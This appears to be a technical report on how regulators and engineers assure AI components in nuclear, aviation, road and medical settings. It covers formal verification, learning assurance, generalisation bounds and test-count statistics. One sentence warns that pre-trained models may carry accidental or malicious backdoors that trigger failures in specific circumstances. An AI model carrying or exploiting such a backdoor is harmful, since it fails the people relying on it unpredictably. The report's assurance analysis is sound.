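The developers of the weld system could reply that much of this criticism is aimed at more ambitious AI. Their model does one task, gives one of two answers and does not change in service. These are advantages, as ONR noted of the proposals in its 2025–26 sandbox. Adelard agrees that more flexible technologies are harder to trust, and that it is harder to foresee everything an autonomous vehicle might do than to foresee a simple classifier's behaviour.

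A narrow task makes wrong answers easier to recognise. But neither narrowing the task nor freezing the model provides a rule for what a crack looks like, or makes the model predictable on scans that differ from those tested.

Most commercial developers start with a model that someone else trained on a large general dataset, then adjust it with their own data. The weld developers might do this because they have few scans of serious cracks. According to Adelard, pre-trained models often come without full records of their code or training data, and may contain accidental or malicious backdoors that cause failures in specific circumstances. For a low-hazard use, the better performance may justify the risk, but the duty holder needs enough detail about the original training data to show that it is relevant.

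### What formal verification can prove

Ordinary tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification addresses this problem more directly, using software to try to prove mathematically that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set.

The most common property for image models is local robustness. For the weld system, it might say that if the model reports a defect in a given scan, it also reports a defect in every scan whose pixels differ from the original by at most two brightness levels. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so researchers write this limit as 2/255. In symbols, if x₀ is the original scan, the property is:

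*score for "defect" at x > score for "no defect" at x, for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ 2/255 at every pixel i.*

Even a small scan of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixels. If each pixel can take five values, there are about 10²⁸⁶³ possible scans, far too many to test.

A toy model shows how a proof can cover them all. Suppose its input is two pixels, one on a suspected crack with brightness 100 and one on the metal beside it with brightness 120, and it reports a defect if the difference is more than 10. If each pixel can change by up to 2 in either direction, the smallest possible difference is 118 − 102 = 16, so the model reports the defect for all 25 combinations and nobody has to test them one by one. If each pixel can change by up to 6, the difference can fall to 114 − 106 = 8, and the model misses the defect. The property is then false, and those two values are a counterexample.

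Real networks have many layers. A verification tool works from the input to the output, using the limits on the possible values in one layer to calculate limits for the next. These limits are often too wide, because they allow combinations of values that cannot occur together. If they still guarantee the right answer, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool can divide the problem into smaller cases and try again, until it proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

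Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams took part, and the main track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 tools competed, and the main track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems in total (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers) to 138 million.

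The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that one of the organisers entered for comparison settled 1,551.

Nearly a third of the problems behind the 94% figure involved small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The network with 138 million parameters appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel, so the figure is not a success rate for large image models.

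A better guide to image recognition is a set of networks that Kaulen trained specifically to resist small changes. He tested some of them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and used α,β-CROWN to check 10,000 images per network. "Certified accuracy" here is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proves that no permitted change alters the answer:

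| Network and permitted change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Greater width, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Greater width, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The wider network was slightly more accurate than the standard one at 2/255, but the tool could prove less about it. The network trained to resist larger changes was much less accurate even on unaltered images. A duty holder who wanted proofs for the weld model might therefore have to accept one that finds fewer cracks.

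An assessor would also need evidence about the verification tool. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and an early version of the tool Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a late software bug. The organisers usually did not know the right answers in advance, so a false proof could go unnoticed unless another tool found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that others can check. Even a correct proof may differ slightly from how the running system behaves, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results.

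Local robustness means only that the answer stays the same under small changes to the input. Its main limit is that the answer may be wrong to begin with. A model that answered "no defect" to every scan would be perfectly robust. The permitted changes may also be much smaller than those in a plant. One set of competition problems covered camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, while a technician might place a scanner several millimetres out of position.

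Researchers can describe more realistic changes with a second network that generates altered images. In another set of problems, the tools had to prove that a model recognised handwritten digits correctly when the generator slanted them by any amount within set limits. For welds, this approach would cover more useful variations, but the duty holder would have to show that the generated scans resemble real ones.

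Formal verification suits components with a few inputs that have a physical meaning. The competition includes ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks, each with about 13,000 parameters, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network's five inputs describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers can state in physical terms what the advice should be. They cannot do the same for the weld system, because nobody can describe every possible crack as a condition on pixel values. A proof of robustness would therefore support the safety case's claim that small brightness changes do not alter particular answers, but it would not show that the system finds 90% of serious defects.

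### Whether explanations support a safety claim

Explanation and interpretability methods are meant to show what a model's answer depends on. For an image model, a common kind of explanation highlights the pixels that most influenced the answer. If it highlighted a scanner's serial number in the corner of the weld image, the developers would have found a serious problem that a good test score might have hidden.

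The absence of such a warning is much weaker evidence. If the highlighted pixels lie on the crack, they help explain that one answer, provided the method describes the model accurately. The assessor still cannot tell from them how the model will treat a different crack. Adelard's 2021 study for ONR distinguished understanding why a system produced an output from predicting its output for a new input. It found neither feasible for most commercial AI products at the time.

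Five years later, Adelard still judged that current AI technologies could not meaningfully explain why they had produced an output, and that explainability for complex models was at an early stage of research. This is an expert judgement about the field, not the result of an experiment on weld images. It does not rule out using explanations to look for faults, but it gives an assessor no basis for accepting a safety claim just because the explanations look sensible.

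Many models also give a confidence score with each answer, and an operator could easily mistake that score for an explanation or a guarantee. A score of 97% does not necessarily mean that the model is right 97 times in 100. Adelard found little evidence of how such scores relate to the probability of a correct answer and advised operators not to rely on them.

A duty holder could instead choose a model that people can follow. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, perhaps about the length and contrast of a line. An assessor can read the questions and see which combinations of answers lead to "no defect". Such a model may miss more cracks, so the duty holder would have to decide whether the better evidence justifies using it.

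Explanations may be more useful after a failure. ONR expects a licensee to understand why an outcome differed from what it intended. The 2021 study suggested that a licensee might partly meet such expectations by finding out whether the cause was insufficient training data, a software failure or something else. This is less demanding than explaining every answer. For the weld system, it could show whether the plant should collect more scans or repair the surrounding software.

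### Obstacles of principle and gaps in present methods

A complete specification is largely impossible in principle for tasks like weld inspection, where AI is used because nobody can write an exact rule. But an inspector can cut open a weld and measure the crack, so there is a right answer even without a rule for finding the crack in the scan. The duty holder can therefore still make some safety claims, such as a detection rate for a defined group of welds, if enough suitable tests support them.

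Testing every input is impossible in principle for both ordinary software and learned components. With a learned component, engineers also lack a good way to reason from tested inputs to untested ones. Formal verification already does this for some properties, which suggests that the problem is at least partly a limitation of current techniques.

The difficulties of tracing behaviour to its causes and predicting the effects of retraining also look like limits of current techniques. The 2021 study described black-box AI systems as impossible to understand "even in principle", but Adelard's 2026 report says significant progress is possible if developers make explainability a clearer aim from the start. The later view is more convincing, because someone with full access to a model can inspect every weight and repeat every calculation. They still lack a practical way to use those numbers to predict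 reliably how the model will behave on new scans.

The lack of settled standards is the most practical of these gaps. Committees could fill part of it without a scientific breakthrough, for example by agreeing on how developers should record training data or when a change requires new tests. To support production excellence as software standards do now, the new standards would also need evidence that following them leads to safer models.

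## The same gap in aviation, road transport and medicine

Other industries apply different rules to components that learn in the same way, so comparing them helps test whether nuclear panels struggled simply because nuclear rules are strict. Aviation regulators have met nearly the same problem as ONR and have so far kept learned components out of the most critical roles. Driverless taxis and AI medical devices are already in public use, but nobody had to prove first that the learned component was reliable on its own.

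### Why aircraft software tests lose their meaning

Engineers who test conventional aircraft software measure how much of the code their tests have run, so they can find the parts that remain untested. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers learn almost nothing about a neural network from this measure. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The three engineers work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, companies that want to certify such systems.

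In *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) also judged that its certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. A special condition is an extra requirement for a design that the existing rules were not written to cover.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in describing what should replace the missing evidence. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA proposed learning assurance, a process for showing with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, perform well on new data and tolerate disturbances. The paper is guidance for early applicants and not yet a binding rule.

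### Learning assurance step by step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V underneath for data and training, making a W. One of its worked examples is a camera system that guides a landing aircraft.

The applicant first plans the whole process, then sets the requirements. These include how well the component must perform and the limits within which it must operate, which EASA calls the operational design domain. For the landing camera, the limits might cover brightness, weather and blur from vibration. The applicant also sets requirements for the data, such as where the images come from, how accurately people label them and how well they represent real approaches. Specialists then review the operating limits and how those limits depend on one another.

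The next step is to collect and label the images and divide them into training, validation and test sets. In a safety-related application, the test set must not share any images with the other two. The applicant must also check whether the images cover the operating limits. One method is to divide each condition into bands and count the images in each combination of bands. With ten bands per condition, three conditions give 1,000 combinations, but six give a million, many of which will be empty.

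Even a full set of combinations can miss something important, because nobody can list every background that might appear behind a runway. EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project on approving machine learning, to find concrete ways of complying with learning assurance. The project found that checking completeness usually takes extensive expert work and judgement, case by case.

Before training, the applicant describes the type of model, chooses the learning method and sets acceptable levels for accuracy and stability. It must also confirm that the model will not learn in service, since EASA does not currently accept systems that do. After training, the applicant verifies the model with the test set.

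The applicant then moves the model from the powerful computers used to train it to the smaller computer on board, where differences in hardware and software can change its answers slightly. The applicant has to show that the move has not degraded the model, and test it again in its final form. In the last part of the W, the applicant returns to ordinary engineering and checks the complete component against its requirements.

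This process demands more than a good test score. It would catch many of the errors in the weld example, such as test images the developers had already used for training. But it doesn't solve the problem Adelard identified for ONR, that good data don't guarantee a good model. EASA tries to address this with a further objective, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model can perform in service than in development.

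### A guarantee about data the model has not seen

EASA asks the applicant for a "generalisation bound". Let *G* be the difference between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate in service. A bound states that *G* is smaller than some tolerance ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. One standard result gives the tolerance as:

*ε = √( [d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N )*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern the chosen family of models can fit. The guarantee gets tighter as *N* increases and looser as *d* increases.

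With δ set at 1%, the formula gives about 0.03 for a simple model with *d* = 10 trained on 100,000 images, so the error rate in service should be within about three percentage points of the rate in training. For a large network with *d* = 1,000,000 trained on a million images, it gives 0.83. A guarantee that the error rate will not rise by more than 83 percentage points is worthless. To reduce that bound to three points, the developers would need more than nine billion images.

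These values of *d* are invented, but EASA reached the same conclusion about real systems. It acknowledges in its paper that the bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too loose unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It suggests that applicants can meanwhile obtain bounds from the testing phase that don't depend on the model's complexity. The guarantee then depends on the number and choice of tests, as it did for the weld system.

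Both kinds of bound also assume that the data resemble what the system will meet in use. Software engineers call the expected pattern of use the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explicitly includes this profile in its method for estimating reliability, because a component's reliability can depend on how people use it.

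Suppose the landing camera errs on 0.1% of clear approaches and 5% of foggy ones. If 2% of approaches are foggy, its overall error rate is about 0.2%. At an airport where 20% are foggy, the same model has an error rate of about 1.1%, more than five times as high.

### What European regulators will accept

EASA limits learned components in two separate ways, by how much authority they have and by how serious their failure would be. For authority, it uses three main levels:

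| Level | What the AI may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provide information or advice | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Choose and carry out some actions | Oversees the AI and can override it at any time |
| 3 | Decide and act with full authority | Monitors remotely or takes no part |

The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA proposed a new issue that would extend it to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026). Extending the guidance to these systems does not mean that EASA is ready to approve them.

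EASA sets a stricter limit on how serious the effects of an error can be. Aviation grades components from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA initially accepts learned components only at grade C or below, and only at grade D if the model learns from unlabelled data. An applicant cannot give a learned component a lower grade by arguing that it is only one part of a larger system.

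The two limits are independent. A Level 1 system that only advises a pilot could be too critical for EASA if bad advice at the wrong moment could cause a crash. An automatic system that sorts maintenance reports might have a lot of authority but little effect on safety.

EASA draws a similar distinction for software tools that aviation companies use. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. By this rule, the radiograph system in ONR's sandbox would need qualification, because nobody would check all the images it cleared.

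The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits than EASA does. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argued that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if nobody can understand or trace their decision-making. EASA also wants explanations, but accepts that applicants may not always be able to "open the black box" and allows other measures to address the remaining risk. The pilots' rule, taken literally, would exclude most image-recognition networks however well they performed. EASA's approach could allow them, but someone would still have to show that the other measures are adequate.

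### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI and, according to Unmanned Airspace, addresses Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal is meant to connect these specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. EASA's September 2026 conference paper describes the first proposal but does not mention the second.

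The proposal also responds to the EU's AI Act. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

Industry is meanwhile writing a standard that applicants could follow. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International (American) and EUROCAE (European) has worked on AI since 2019. Its standard for aircraft systems with machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting information due six months later. Until it is published, applicants have no agreed standard for the machine-learning part of the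 work. Adelard found the same gap in production excellence in nuclear power.

### An advisory network as the American test case

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, works through individual projects first and plans to generalise from them later. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of these projects produced an agreed way to show compliance for a neural network.

Collins Aerospace designed the network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operating limits and the origin of its training data. Collins and the FAA then recorded in a formal issue paper what evidence would satisfy the rules.

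They had deliberately chosen an easy case. The function is grade D, and the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. The network also imitates an existing algorithm, so engineers should be able to generate correct answers for as many test cases as they like. The developers of the landing camera and the weld system have no such algorithm. The agreement shows that a regulator can accept evidence about a low-criticality learned component, but it gives little guidance on a component that must recognise things in images.

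Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA, the European aviation regulator, to issue its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper names no approved system. In it, EASA describes AI as moving from research into practical use and expects the early applications to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

### Road vehicles: a safety case before use and crash data afterwards

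Car makers have long followed ISO 26262, an international standard for faults in electronics and software. Another, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as when a working camera system mistakes a white lorry for the sky. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI, manage their data throughout its life, build an argument that the AI is safe enough and keep checking it in use. It sets no universal detection rate or mileage that would show the AI is safe enough, so developers must justify their own targets.

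UN vehicle rules take a similar approach. Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, allowed a car to drive itself in its lane on motorways at low speed. UN regulators have since drawn up broader rules for automated driving that require the manufacturer to provide a safety case. Authorities assess the case, audit how the company manages safety and check its claims with track and road tests. The manufacturer must also report on safety after the vehicles enter service. As in nuclear power, the assessor must still judge whether the tested situations represent the untested ones.

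The United States does not require this kind of approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, few of which concern automated driving. The best evidence therefore comes from vehicles already on the road. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has the longest published record of driving without a person at the wheel.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared this record with crash rates for human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 from reports that companies must file with the federal regulator. They then matched the human figures to the same areas and types of road and vehicle. The peer-reviewed study found the following differences:

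| Crashes compared | Reduction against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All types, with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Between vehicles at junctions, with any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Between vehicles at junctions, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were few such crashes, but even its lower end favours Waymo. The distance was too short to support any conclusion about deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash or death for every 80 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver could easily cover 56.7 million miles without one. A convincing comparison would take hundreds of millions of miles.

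The study has other limits. Waymo employees wrote it, although outsiders can check much of the crash data. Human drivers often fail to report minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate part of the benchmark. Waymo also updated its software during the period, so the figures cover a series of versions. These limits are reasons for caution about the exact percentages, but reporting errors alone are unlikely to explain such large differences.

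The crash rate applies to the whole service, including its sensors, maps, conventional software, remote staff and choice of streets. An assessor could not use it to work out how often the learned component fails to detect a pedestrian. That figure may not be needed to decide whether to let the service run, but it would be very important to a company that wanted to use the same component in a different vehicle.

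Waymo's record also can't support another company's safety claims. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and the suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023 after pedestrians were injured. All three companies built automated cars, but with different systems and very different results.

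### Medicine: many approved devices and uneven evidence

US regulators have authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. Most of the devices were authorised after the manufacturer showed that its product was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often requires no new clinical trial. Authorisation therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone has measured the device's effect on patients.

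Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, found no published clinical evidence for 226 (43%) of 521 AI devices authorised in the United States. Only 22 of the 521 had been tested in a randomised trial, which compares patients treated with and without the device and gives the strongest evidence of benefit.

European figures for radiology were worse at first but have improved. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen et al., 2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence of effectiveness for 64 of 100 products on sale in Europe. Antonissen and colleagues repeated the exercise for 173 products in 2025 and found no such evidence for about a third.

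A device with no published studies may still have been tested, since manufacturers can give regulators data that they never publish, and a low-risk device may not need a trial. But outside experts cannot use unpublished data to confirm a manufacturer's claims. Published studies also vary in what they can show. For example, a study of stored scans from one hospital can show that a device finds tumours in those scans, but not whether it will work with another hospital's scanners or help patients live longer.

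The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024 to work on such questions with manufacturers. Its first round dealt with invented statements in AI-drafted text for radiology reports, how to explain a prediction to a clinician, and how hospitals could notice a device's performance getting worse. Participants in ONR's sandbox raised problems similar to the last two, although their systems examined welds and gloveboxes.

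### Where the industries differ

Assessors in all these industries have trouble inferring a learned component's future behaviour from its design and a limited set of tests. They differ in what else they can rely on:

| | Reactor protection | Aviation | Driverless taxis | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome data** | Very few real demands | Many flights, but few accidents | Many trips and enough crashes to compare | Many patients, but outcomes can take years and often go unrecorded |
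| **Worst result of one failure** | A large release of radioactivity | Hundreds of deaths | Usually a few deaths or injuries | Usually harm to one patient |
| **Safe state** | Shutdown, with continued cooling | None in flight until the aircraft lands | A stop, if the place is safe | A clinician reads the scan without AI |
| **Control over the setting** | High in normal operation, lower in an accident | High for routes and crews, low for weather | Low, although a company can choose its streets | Moderate, since scanners and patients vary |

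The industries' statistical evidence differs most in how much outcome data they have. Driverless taxis meet other road users constantly, and human drivers crash often enough to provide a benchmark. A reactor protection system, however, may go a year or more without a genuine demand. At one demand a year, even 400 reactors with identical systems would take more than a century to accumulate the 46,000 failure-free demands needed to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands.

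Engineers test conventional protection software by simulating demands on the system. They could do the same with a learned component, but the result would depend heavily on how closely the simulated signals resembled those of a real accident, and there are very few real accidents to compare them with. Waymo's crash record avoids this particular problem because it comes from driving on real streets.

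The severity of a single failure determines whether it is acceptable to gather safety evidence by waiting for failures in service. A self-driving taxi company can start with a few cars and stop if they crash too often. This still exposes the public to a risk it did not choose, as Herzberg's death showed, but the harm from each crash is limited. No regulator could let an operator measure a reactor protection system's failure rate this way. Medical imaging is closer to the taxis, but one model may repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals before anyone connects the cases.

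Designers can also rely on a safe state, because a simple device can sometimes bring the system there whatever the AI does. This is easier for reactors than for aircraft, since operators can shut a reactor down. The fallback needs its own evidence, as an accident in October 2023 showed. A Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over to a safe position.

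Nuclear plants also have the advantage of controlling the setting, at least for routine work. A licensee can fix the lighting in a glovebox or standardise the scanner that inspects a weld, which reduces the number of situations it has to test. A robot that handles thousands of harmless dummy items in such a setting could build up useful statistics quickly. A protection system doesn't have this advantage, because its most important inputs come from accidents that take the plant outside its normal conditions.

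## Stating a testable claim and counting the tests it needs

A duty holder without a long service record has to rely mainly on tests. Testers need a claim that a test result could clearly contradict, unlike "the AI is safe". The claim should specify a particular function, the limits on where it applies, the error that matters, how often that error may happen and how confident the assessor should be. A short calculation then gives the number of tests needed.

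### The parts of a testable claim

For the weld system, a testable claim might have these parts (the details are invented):

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Function | A named, frozen version of the system sorts weld radiographs into "cleared" and "possible defect". |
| Operating limits | Stainless-steel pipe welds 10 to 30 millimetres thick, radiographed with a named scanner at a set exposure |
| Type of error | Clearing a film that shows a defect serious enough to need action |
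| Rate | At most one in ten of the films that show such a defect |
| Confidence level | 95% |

If the "one in ten" rate referred to all films, a useless system could meet the claim. For example, if 1% of films show a serious defect, a system that cleared every film would be right 99% of the time but miss every serious defect.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, state a testable claim for a component that recognises stop signs. The probability that it misses a sign without giving a warning must be below 0.002, at a confidence level of 99.99%. False detections don't count as failures, because the claim concerns cars that cross a junction without stopping. A missed sign doesn't count either if the component reports that it is unsure, because the rest of the car can then act cautiously.

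The same researchers allow for use outside the operating limits. A car tested on German roads may cross into France, or Germany may change the design of its signs. Since nobody can test everything outside the limits, the researchers assume the component fails every time it is used there. If 0.05% of uses fall outside the limits, the permitted failure rate inside them drops from 0.2% to about 0.15%.

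One target in ONR's 2025–26 sandbox is harder to test. The preliminary objective for the sludge system was to characterise at least two of every three falling drops correctly. In ONR's summary, the target has no confidence level and does not distinguish between overestimating and underestimating how runny the sludge is, although these errors could lead an operator to overfill or underfill a container. It is also unclear how many sets of three must succeed. If its errors were independent, a system that is right about 80% of drops would get at least two right in about 90% of sets.

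The confidence level describes how hard the test is to pass by luck. At 95% confidence, a system that falls just short of the claim will pass no more than 5% of the time. The probability that the claim is true also depends on what the assessors knew before the test, so a pass does not by itself mean the claim is 95% likely to be true.

### Missed defects and false alarms

Many image classifiers give each film a score, and developers choose the threshold at which the system reports a defect. A lower threshold catches more defects but also flags more sound welds. ONR wants the duty holder to consider this balance when writing the requirements, because missed defects create a safety risk while false alarms create extra work.

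Suppose that a plant has 10,000 films, of which 100 show a serious defect. With invented but plausible error rates, three thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Defects found | Defects missed | False alarms | Films to review | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 2,078 | 80.2% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 495 | 585 | 95.0% |
| High | 75 | 25 | 99 | 174 | 98.8% |

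The high threshold gives the most correct answers but also misses the most defects, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety. The low threshold misses only two defects, but the radiographer has to read about twelve times as many films. If most of the flagged films turn out to be fine, the radiographer may start to dismiss flags too quickly. The claim therefore needs a limit on each type of error, and both limits must hold at the same threshold. If developers quote the detection rate from one threshold and the false-alarm rate from another, they describe performance that the system can't deliver at any single threshold.

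### The rule for tests without a failure

Suppose that a system fails on each demand with probability *p*. It succeeds on one demand with probability 1 − *p*, and on *n* independent demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a claim that the failure probability is no more than *p*, the testers choose *n* large enough that a system at the limit would rarely get through without a failure. At 95% confidence, the condition is:

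*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).*

For a detection rate of 90%, *p* is 0.1. A system with exactly this rate would find 28 defects out of 28 with probability 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, which is slightly too high. With 29 defects the probability is 4.7%, so the smallest test that can support the claim is 29 defects found out of 29.

When *p* is small, the answer is close to 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3. Engineers can use this as a quick check:

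| Claimed limit on failure | Testing without a failure needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 demands | 29 demands |
| 1 in 100 demands | 299 demands |
| 1 in 1,000 demands | about 3,000 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 demands |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour | about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

The rule also applies to human error rates. ONR reports that the existing manual process for sorting certain waste items has never sent one to the wrong place, and that the developers want the AI version to match that record. If workers had sorted 3,000 items without an error (ONR gives no number), their true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The developers would have to decide whether their target is 1 in 1,000 or zero, which no finite test can demonstrate.

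### Tests that allow some misses

The test with 29 defects is cheap, but good systems often fail it. A system that truly finds 95% of defects will miss at least one of the 29 more than three times in four. Larger tests can allow some misses and still support the claim of 90% detection at 95% confidence:

| Misses allowed | Defects needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 98% |
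|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |
| 3 | 76 | 47% | 93% |

The testers must choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for 29 defects, see one miss, and add 17 more defects to try to reach 45 out of 46. A system with a true detection rate of 90% now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 4.7% to 7.2%. If they extend the test again to 61 defects after a second miss, that probability reaches 9%. A duty holder can plan a test in stages, but each stage then needs stricter limits to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

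A large test also needs a margin, as the stop-sign example shows. Kläs and colleagues assume 100,000 images that contain a stop sign. A failure rate of 0.2% would produce 200 misses on average, but the testers must see fewer than 149 to reach 99.99% confidence. With the allowance for use outside the operating limits, they could accept only a little over 100.

### Why testing cannot support the lowest failure rates

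Regulators have had good reasons to ask for failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is the limit for catastrophic failure conditions in civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a system met this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They were concerned that nobody could show that complex software met the limit.

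They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their model of such ignorance, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is:

*t₀ / (t₀ + t).*

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can be 91% sure that the next 100 hours will be failure-free, but only 50% sure of the next 1,000 and 9% sure of the next 10,000. To be 50% sure of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion. An observer who had strong reasons for confidence before the test would need fewer hours, but those reasons also need evidence.

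Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system whose developers corrected each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Developers usually find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the count of failure-free hours has to start again after each change.

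A supplier's good record adds less evidence than people might expect. If all ten products of a development method have succeeded, and an observer had no earlier opinion of the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next one will also succeed. That may be reassuring for an office program, but a protection system needs much stronger evidence. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

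In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how long the tests would take. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

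Butler and Finelli found that testers can shorten the test if a system receives inputs infrequently in service. If it receives one input an hour, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 32 years instead of 1.14 million. At one input a day, it takes about 16 months. They thought this would rarely help with aircraft controls, which process many inputs every second.

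This kind of acceleration can help testers of a reactor protection system, which faces very few real demands. If each simulated demand takes ten minutes, ten test machines could run 30,000 of them in three weeks. That makes 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the best figure ONR normally accepts, a practical target for testing. Someone must still establish the right response to each demand.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the standard's highest integrity level, but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

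### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known application of this reasoning to AI. It examines how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The American average is roughly one death for every 80 million miles, so by the zero-failure rule a fleet would need to drive 240 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 11 years to cover that distance.

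Small improvements take much longer to prove, because the company has to count enough deaths to distinguish its fleet's death rate from that of human drivers. By a rough calculation, a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have to drive more than 4 billion miles, and dozens of people would die in its crashes, before it had an even chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence.

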